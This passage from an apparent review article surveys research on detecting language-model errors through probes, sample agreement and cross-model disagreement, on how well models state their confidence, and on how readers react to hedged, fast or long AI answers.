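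When Orgad and colleagues used a correctness probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, it sometimes picked a correct answer that the model rarely gave. In one group of questions, the same wrong answer made up at least half the samples and the right answer appeared at least once. Choosing with the probe substantially improved accuracy on this group, and gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups. A majority vote would nearly always choose the repeated error there, so the probe must use something other than agreement. The experiment can't show this for the model's firmest misconceptions, where no sample is correct, because the probe can only choose among the samples.

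Increasing model size doesn't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

### Comparing the answer with other models

A second model may not have learned the same falsehood as the first. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses disagreement between models to catch confident errors. The MIT Jameel Clinic's notice, *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, lists the work under ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

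The method needs only the text of the answers and a measure of how similar two answers are in meaning. Let $\bar s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among the model's own answers, and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Then:

$$\text{AU} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = \bar s_{\text{self}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{cross}}$$

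Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is how much the model disagrees with itself. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is how much more it disagrees with other models than with itself. Total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two, so the model's disagreement with itself cancels out, and TU measures only how much its answers differ from those of the other models.

Suppose four other models answer the same questions as the generator above, and similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. None of the four models gives any of the generator's dates for the author's birthday.

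| Case | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's birthday | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Goldfish, one other model also says "three seconds" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Goldfish, all four others say "three seconds" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of France, all four others say "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison catches the goldfish error in the second row and misses it in the third, where the models share the misconception.

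Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five, so both methods used ten samples. Total uncertainty, the sum of self-disagreement and epistemic uncertainty (EU), had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement alone on every task. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had higher EU than right ones, as the method requires. On SimpleQA, using the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance.

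The gain was also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When the system rejected the most doubtful fifth of its answers, accuracy on the rest was 73% using the total and 75% using self-disagreement alone. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute small gains like this to questions with several valid answers, which make models differ even when they are right. Shared misconceptions could also keep the gain small, and the researchers warn that their method can miss errors when models have similar training data.

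Estimates of how often models share errors depend on the counting method. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model probably knew many of those answers, which would make the overlap small. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Part of the excess may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Comparing a model's answers with those of other models may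 therefore become less effective at detecting errors as models improve.

Developers can choose models that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their replies to open-ended prompts. Replies that compress well together share patterns of text. On ten other tests, the score for shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, after a correction for chance that allows for tempting wrong options. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

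### Probes and the model's own verdict

In most of the examples used to train a correctness probe, the model would itself judge correctly whether the answer is right. The probe could therefore learn to predict the model's judgment instead of correctness, and the usual test would show high accuracy either way.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two with cases in which they conflict:

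1. Sample eight answers to each question and keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Choose one of each.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each answer.
3. In a separate prompt, ask the model whether it believes the answer is correct. Keep the pair only if the probability of "Yes" is at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers.
4. Subtract the average activations of the wrong answers from those of the right answers. The result is a direction that should point towards correctness.
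5. Use this direction to score answers in another subject, looking only at correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

An example of an endorsed error is the answer 197 to "What is 14 × 14?", which the model assigned an 86% probability of being correct. A direction that tracks truth should score rejected correct answers higher than endorsed errors like this one, while a direction that tracks the model's verdict should score the errors higher.

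Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and on questions about film actors, applying the direction built on each subject to the other. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than correct answers that it rejected. For a randomly chosen answer of each kind, the chance of this ranged from 57% to 87%. The labels used to build the direction recorded only correctness, yet the scores tended to follow the model's verdict.

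Lu then built a separate direction for each. Let $\mu$ be the average activations of a group, with R or W for right or wrong answers and Y or N for the model's verdict:

$$W_{\text{verdict}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_{RY}-\mu_{RN})+(\mu_{WY}-\mu_{WN})\bigr]$$

$$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_{RY}-\mu_{WY})+(\mu_{RN}-\mu_{WN})\bigr]$$

The first compares "Yes" with "No" verdicts while holding correctness fixed. The second compares right with wrong answers while holding the verdict fixed.

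| Transfer | AUROC of the verdict direction for verdicts | AUROC of the truth direction for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Between mathematics and films (8 comparisons) | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| From either subject to MMLU or TruthfulQA (16 comparisons) | 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.49 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that the supposed truth direction ranked the answers the wrong way round. In these cases the verdict is always the opposite of the truth, so any trace of the verdict in the truth direction lowers its score.

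This is good evidence that simple correctness probes can read the model's verdict. It doesn't show that the activations contain nothing else, because Lu tested only linear directions built from averages. Lu also built those directions only from mathematics and film questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of eight samples. MMLU and TruthfulQA could include questions that the model always gets wrong, but Lu used them only for testing, with the listed options inserted as the model's answers. Tan and colleagues instead trained a small neural network specifically on consistent errors, so the two results are compatible. An ordinary probe, trained mostly on errors that the model itself would reject, could still give a misconception a high score.

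Ghosh and colleagues provide less evidence on this question than the name "internal signal" suggests. They trained their probe on disagreement among samples, so even a perfect probe would label a consistent misconception "consistent". The actual probe's output also barely correlated with the model's stated confidence (0.086 across the pooled test questions).

Calibrating each signal separately for each combination of model and question set raised the correlation to 0.83. This mostly reflects differences in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 20% of one question set right and 80% of another. Calibration moves both signals towards 20% on the first set and 80% on the second. The signals then correlate strongly across the two sets, even if they flag different answers as wrong within each set.

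### Moving a probe to new questions

A probe that detects truth should work on any subject and any form of sentence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two probes failed this test "in very basic ways": Azaria and Mitchell's, which failed on negated statements, and one by Burns and colleagues that needs no labelled answers. The results came from one model, LLaMA 30B, according to *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of the work. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, even if language models have beliefs, such methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons.

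Later work found better transfer to negation. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the conclusion that the probe was at fault and suggests that success depends more on the model. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts, using Llama models of different sizes. More capable models had more consistent truth directions. But the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low standard for a probe meant to detect errors.

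Transfer between tasks is harder. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten sets of questions and tested each probe on the other sets. The probes worked well on the sets they were trained on. For one Mistral model, a probe that read the tokens containing the answer had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia, against 0.75 for the best token-probability method. Most probes also scored above chance (0.5) on other tasks, partly because the researchers counted reversed rankings as successes, turning an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Even with this allowance, the probes rarely did better on those tasks than token probabilities, which need no training.

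Probes transferred fairly well mainly between tasks that use similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of task. A developer could still use such a probe on a help desk that handles a narrow range of questions, but would need new labelled examples before using it for anything else.

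If a probe fails to transfer to new subjects, that is evidence against a general truth signal, but successful transfer isn't enough to establish one. The verdict direction in Lu's experiment transferred from mathematics to film actors and to two other tests. A probe can therefore work on a new subject because it detects something general about how models evaluate answers, including when they rate wrong answers as correct.

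### When most errors come from ignorance

An internal signal can be useful even if it tracks only self-agreement. If a model's errors are mostly guesses about facts it never learned, a signal that detects guesses will catch most errors. The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues removed most of the wrong SimpleQA answers for three of the four models, so it would be worth using even if it never caught a misconception.

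The value of checking whether a model's samples agree depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a model makes 300 errors in 1,000 questions, of which 240 vary between samples and 60 are the same every time. If the check catches 80% of the varying errors and none of the consistent ones, it removes 192 errors and leaves 108. A larger model might make only 60 varying errors and the same 60 consistent ones. The check then removes 48 errors and leaves 72. Fewer errors reach the reader, but the check misses 60% of the larger model's errors, compared with 36% of the smaller model's.

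The errors that survive are also harder for the reader to detect. If the program labels answers that pass a consistency check, the false goldfish answer gets the same label as "Paris". Sampling is therefore a reasonable filter for obscure names and dates, but a poor one for medical or legal subjects where false claims circulate widely.

### A test that would decide between the two explanations

The two explanations make different predictions about questions on which the model is consistently wrong. If the signal tracks only agreement or the model's verdict, it should not distinguish those answers from consistent correct ones. If it tracks truth, it should rank the correct ones higher. A decisive experiment would need several controls:

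1. Sample each question many times and keep only the answers that never change in meaning, whether right or wrong.
2. Ask the model for its verdict and keep only the answers that it endorses, so that neither agreement nor the verdict can separate the two groups.
3. Train the probe on some subjects and test it on others.
4. Compare it with a classifier that sees only the words of the question, and with a probe on a different model that reads the same answers.
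5. Have people check the answer key.

Questions that every model is marked wrong on are often faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and the answer key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. A probe that gave the models' answers high scores on those six questions would have been marked wrong even though it was right.

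The experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closest to separating truth from self-agreement. When tested across subjects on consistent errors, their probes had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.79, which suggests that activations contain more than self-agreement. But they did not restrict the correct answers to consistent ones, match the two groups by the model's verdict, or compare the probes with a classifier trained on the question's words. Those controls could lower the scores considerably.

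A positive result would probably still depend on the training text. Many web pages repeat the claim about goldfish and others debunk it, so a network trained on both could represent the claim differently from an undisputed fact. If every page had repeated a falsehood and nothing else in the text conflicted with it, the network would have had no basis for treating it differently from a fact.

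## Whether doubt reaches the reader

Suppose a probe or a set of repeated samples correctly flags the library generator's £10 fee as doubtful. This helps the visitor with the chewed book only if the reply expresses the doubt and the visitor acts on it. The success rates of these two steps multiply, so if a model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and readers heed 60% of those hedges, readers avoid only 36% of the errors.

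Ordinary replies often don't express doubt, because language models don't automatically say how confident they are, as UC Irvine (2025) pointed out in a news release about one of the main experiments on readers. Most of the evidence on stated confidence therefore comes from researchers who asked models to state it, which the library's visitor probably wouldn't think to do.

### Asking a model how sure it is

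In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans examined whether a model can express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models post-trained on human feedback could give well-calibrated numbers for short factual answers when suitably prompted. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), however, Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence was often too high and changed with the prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step gave better calibration than asking only for a rating.

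These results leave open how stated confidence behaves across different kinds of question. Michael and colleagues tested this with 11 models and six sets of questions, and preregistered their main analyses. Five models were marketed as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4), and six were chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1).

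Each model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions it gave a probability for every option, and the researchers compared the highest one with the answer key. These are the averages over the 11 models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
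| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, false about half the time | 52% | 69% |

Michael and colleagues report average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79% overall. The results for the separate sets give lower averages, about 81% and 72% when weighted by the number of questions, but the gap is nine points either way.

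That average hides errors in both directions. The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists had already found this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It makes a stated confidence hard to interpret, because a reader who sees "85%" would need to raise it for a question about a reading passage and lower it for a logic puzzle.

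A reader who chooses between two models by their stated confidence can do worse than one who ignores it. On the logic puzzles, o3 was right 97% of the time and GPT-4o 36% of the time, but average stated confidence was 82% for o3 and 86% for GPT-4o. A reader who trusted the more confident model would have chosen the less accurate one.

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence on HaluEval, although only 52% of the answers were true. Some of the overconfidence on this set may come from the prompt, which told each model that the supplied answer was its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give an answer higher confidence when it appears to be theirs.

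The researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring such replies. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86. Neither choice is likely to have created the hard-easy effect, but the study does not show how models hedge of their own accord.

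### Guessing an age at death

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so any of these could explain the differences in overconfidence. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to change the difficulty while keeping the task the same:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25.
2. The model guesses his age at death, for example 78.
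3. The model states its confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. This margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
4. The researchers use official US life tables to calculate the actual probability that the guess falls within the margin.

For a guess $k$, a margin of $r$ years, a minimum age $a$ and a sex $s$, that probability is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

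Here $S_i$ is the chance that someone aged $a$ lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Each term is therefore the chance of dying at age $i$, and the sum covers all the ages within the margin.

This gives every answer a known probability of being right, whereas an ordinary test only shows whether the answer was right. It also gives each question a ceiling, the probability that the best possible guess is right. The average ceiling was 56.8%, so even the best possible guesses would often be wrong.

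With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5% and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The chance of being right rose by 82 points between these two conditions, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models:

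| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess was within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence figures that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The two groups guessed almost equally well, so the difference comes almost entirely from the confidence they stated. In the fourth row, a value of 1 means that confidence did not change with the difficulty of the question. Claude Haiku 3 came closest, at 0.996, with an average confidence of about 80%.

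One possible explanation is that the reasoning models had memorised the life tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. They found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in half of those from o3, and in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. But the Claude reasoning models' ECEs, 0.040 and 0.063, were still lower than any chat model's, so memorisation probably explains only part of the reasoning models' advantage.

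The advantage also depends on the task. On the science trivia, the average ECE was about 0.065 for both reasoning and chat models. On the reading passages, it was 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.15 for chat models. So LifeEval is good evidence that some models can adjust their confidence to an explicit change in difficulty, but it doesn't show that a reasoning model's stated confidence is generally trustworthy.

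### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. Stated confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions become harder or easier. Suppose a model has an average accuracy of $m$ and an accuracy of $a$ on one set of questions. If its average confidence is right overall but moves only a fraction $b$ as far as its accuracy, its confidence on that set is

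$$c = m + b(a - m)$$

and its overconfidence is

$$c - a = (1-b)(m - a)$$

Stated confidence minus accuracy is positive for sets that are harder than average and negative for easier ones. With $m = 75\%$ and $b = 0.5$, a model's stated confidence is 65% on a hard set where it gets 55% right, and 85% on an easy set where it gets 95% right.

A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is the extreme case, with $b = 0$. Her forecasts are too high in dry months and too low in wet ones, yet they are perfectly calibrated over the year. Poor discrimination can therefore produce a hard-easy effect without any general tendency to claim too much.

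This explanation covers only part of the results. It doesn't account for the nine-point average gap unless the questions were unusually hard, which Michael and colleagues accept as part of the reason. They add that a model can lack relevant information without any indication that it is missing. Hidden difficulty is a weaker explanation for the lag on LifeEval, because the prompt stated the margin, and guessing within one year is clearly harder than guessing within 20.

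### Stated confidence and the internal signal

A model may state the wrong confidence because its internal signal is wrong, or because the number it states doesn't match that signal. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. Each model chose an answer from a list and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the internal signal, measured as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer.

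Across individual questions, the average correlation between internal probability and stated confidence was only 0.135, which means that differences in the first account for about 2% of the differences in the second. Averaging each signal over a whole task before comparing them gave a correlation of 0.48. That higher figure is less useful to a reader, who wants to know whether a particular answer is doubtful, not whether that type of task is difficult for the model.

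Post-trained models often gave nearly all their probability to one option, and their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Both tendencies help to explain the weak link. If a model's internal probabilities for three answers are 55%, 75% and 95% and it writes "9" for all of them, nobody can recover the difference from the text. Post-trained models also had a higher calibration error for stated confidence (0.287) than base models (0.191).

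Changing the prompt didn't make the model's stated confidence follow its internal probabilities more closely. Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant text raised the stated confidence and made it follow those probabilities less closely. Telling the model to reflect its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

The study compared two imperfect signals, so a low correlation alone doesn't show which was inaccurate. A weak signal can still be useful to a program. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by stated confidence was right 78.3%. If nine samples gave "£10" with a confidence of 4 out of 10 and seven gave "the price of a new copy" with a confidence of 8, the weighted vote would choose the second answer by 56 to 36. A visitor who reads only one sample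 can't make that comparison.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all 11 of those in the study by Michael and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which appear in an experiment on readers below, are older still. There is some evidence on more recent ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, written by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. These are the results when the prompt gave no context:

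| Model | Correct matches | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The most confident model was the least accurate. For five of the six models, matches given higher confidence were either no more likely to be correct or less likely. But the study used only three texts, which Lee chose because they go against stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. A model that relies on stereotypes will be confidently wrong on such texts, even if its confidence is reasonable on ordinary ones. The results show that severe overconfidence still occurs in 2026 models, but not how common it is.

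A larger study is less informative than its size suggests because its data appear to contain errors. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, ran 24,000 trials on four models and concluded that the weakest was the most overconfident. That model, Kimi K2, averaged 95.7% confidence and 23.3% accuracy. On one multiple-choice test it scored 6.6%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests a fault in the scoring. The confidence figures also look faulty. The paper gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a mean confidence of 86.0 with a standard deviation of 41.0, but numbers between 0 and 100 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 35.

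### What readers infer from an explanation

When a reply contains no confidence number, readers have to judge from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well they do this, in a study that later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*:

1. They recorded the model's internal confidence in its answer. For multiple-choice questions this was the probability of the chosen letter. For short answers it was P(True), the model's verdict on its own answer.
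2. They had the model write an explanation of the answer.
3. They showed people the question and the explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was right.

The 301 participants never saw the model's internal confidence. Most had no expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, so they had little besides the text to judge by.

Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between a model's internal confidence and people's estimates of its accuracy. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's actual accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and the models' internal confidence did better than people's estimates on both measures.

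The choice of questions probably enlarged the overestimate. The researchers picked questions spread fairly evenly from low to high internal confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high for that reason alone. The choice of questions affects the discrimination gap less, because that gap depends on the order of people's estimates, not their general level.

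In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations (short, medium or long) and the opening wording, which suggested low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a problem for generators because they can add plausible detail to a false answer as easily as to a true one. A reply that explains why the library charges £10 for damage, and how to pay it, may persuade more visitors than the figure alone.

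Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanation's opening matched the model's internal confidence. A developer with access to that confidence could therefore convey much of it to readers without printing a number. But the wording can only be as reliable as the internal confidence it reflects, so a misconception that the model repeats with high confidence, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, would sound certain.

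Even without such wording, readers have some ability to tell when an AI is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people relied more on an AI's correct predictions than on its wrong ones. The difference was clearest when they saw only the prediction. This fits the finding about length, since an explanation gives people something persuasive to weigh against their own judgement. However, the type of explanation did not change the overall accuracy of their decisions.

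### How readers respond to a hedge

People respond strongly to explicit statements of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with each of several phrases, including these:

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
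| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, so there were probably about 25 responses per phrase. With so few, chance could easily explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the difference between "I'm not sure" and "I'm sure".

The drop is so large that if a model opens with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" whenever its answers have a 60% chance of being right, nearly everyone will ignore those answers, including the six in ten that are correct. Ignoring them makes sense only if the reader can easily look the answer up.

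Kim, Liao and colleagues studied hedged wording in a 2024 paper whose title begins with "I'm Not Sure, But...". According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), expressing doubt in the first person helps reduce people's overreliance on wrong suggestions, and a hedge should mainly protect people from errors. The 2025 paper also points out that such studies usually record only whether someone accepts or rejects an answer, so they can miss a reader who accepts it with less conviction.

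### Speed and assumed competence

Readers also infer confidence from cues other than wording. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments on this at the University of Waterloo and University College London, with a total of 506 participants. In the first, participants looked at pairs of noisy images and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task and rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100.

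The robot and the person behaved alike, because the same data and formulas determined their choices and response times. Participants still rated the robot as more confident. The effect persisted when the researchers called the robot a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general-knowledge quiz, but it was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions. In the last experiment, changing what participants believed about the agents' abilities also changed how confident they thought the agents were. People apparently assume that machines are good at such tasks and therefore conclude that a machine must be sure of its answer.

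According to Ракурс's news report on the study, *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту*, participants also tended to see agents as more confident when they answered quickly or when the choice looked easy. Speed is a reasonable sign of confidence in people, who usually hesitate over hard decisions, but a poor one in a generator that answers directly, because the network does roughly the same amount of work for each token whether the next word is a known fact or a guess. The delay depends mainly on the length of the reply and how busy the server is. A reasoning model may spend more time on a harder question, so its delay could contain some information, but the reader can't tell whether a slow connection caused it instead.

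In an experiment described in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people who waited 2 seconds for a chatbot's answers to begin appearing rated them as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. This is compatible with fast answers seeming more confident, since an instant reply can seem both sure and careless. In both cases readers are judging the answer by its timing, which a developer could change without making the answer more accurate.

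### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

The studies so far mostly measured impressions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what people do with a wrong answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to answer briefly. The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong.

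In the last three experiments, half the participants won $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
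| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. In the last three experiments combined, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given the AI's wrong answer when they would otherwise have answered correctly.

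The third experiment also recorded participants' confidence. Without the AI and without money at stake, they averaged 30% confidence and 28% accuracy, so they were close to calibrated on average. With the AI, they averaged 76% confidence and 10% accuracy, showing the overconfidence that short, unhedged answers encourage.

In the fourth experiment, participants asked the AI for help only slightly less often when money was at stake, on 4.5 of the six questions compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. Judging by the averages in the table, someone with the AI still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while someone without it lost about 3 cents.

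The results don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that produced wrong advice. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these questions right, though all three failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable on these questions, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that, and those who had generally found chatbots reliable had some reason to trust this one.

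The experiments also lacked a group that received the same wrong answers from another source, such as a friend or a printed card. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, which suggests that AI advice influences people unusually strongly. But those studies used different tasks, and any answer on the screen might discourage people from leaving the box empty. The scoring may also exaggerate the change, because a tentative reply such as "green?" counted as an answer rather than a sign of doubt.

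The experiments did not compare plain answers with hedged ones. IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro about the paper before it was peer reviewed, notes that the paper offers no evidence on whether uncertainty labels or links to sources would help. Other results on hedged wording suggest that far fewer people would have copied the answer if it had read "I'm not sure, maybe it's green."

### Whether a scripted reply misleads in the same way

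The experiments by Steyvers, Marcoccia, Colombatto and their colleagues did not compare a keyword system's prepared replies with a generator's, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question. Some of their findings probably apply to both. The illusion of confidence appeared with a simple robot and a "computer algorithm", which resemble a keyword system at least as much as they resemble ChatGPT. A keyword system also replies almost instantly, even when the match is poor, so if people take speed as a sign of confidence, its poorly matched replies will seem confident too.

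A prepared reply also expresses degrees of doubt less well than a generated one. The library's program sends the same text about returns whether the match score is 0.41 or 0.99, unless the developer has written separate wording for uncertain matches. A generator can vary its wording, though it often doesn't do so usefully.

The keyword system does have two advantages. Its fallback reply, if honestly worded, is much harder to misread than a hedge, because "Sorry, I didn't understand that" gives the visitor no answer to adopt. ELIZA's "I see" would have hidden the failure. A wrong reply from the keyword system also often visibly fails to match the question, while the generator's invented fee is harder to notice as an error because it does concern the damage.

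That mismatch helps only readers who notice it. Every word of the returns reply is true, but it can still mislead a visitor, who may take it as a yes, bring back the chewed book and receive a bill.

In a direct test, researchers could show library visitors the same question with a prepared reply that doesn't fit it, a generated reply that states a false fee, or a generated reply with a hedge. They would ask each visitor how likely the reply is to be right and what the visitor would do next. The replies would have to be equal in length and speed, since both affect people's judgements. Beliefs about the machine also affect judgements, so the researchers would have to swap the labels, with some visitors seeing the generated text described as a reply written by library staff.
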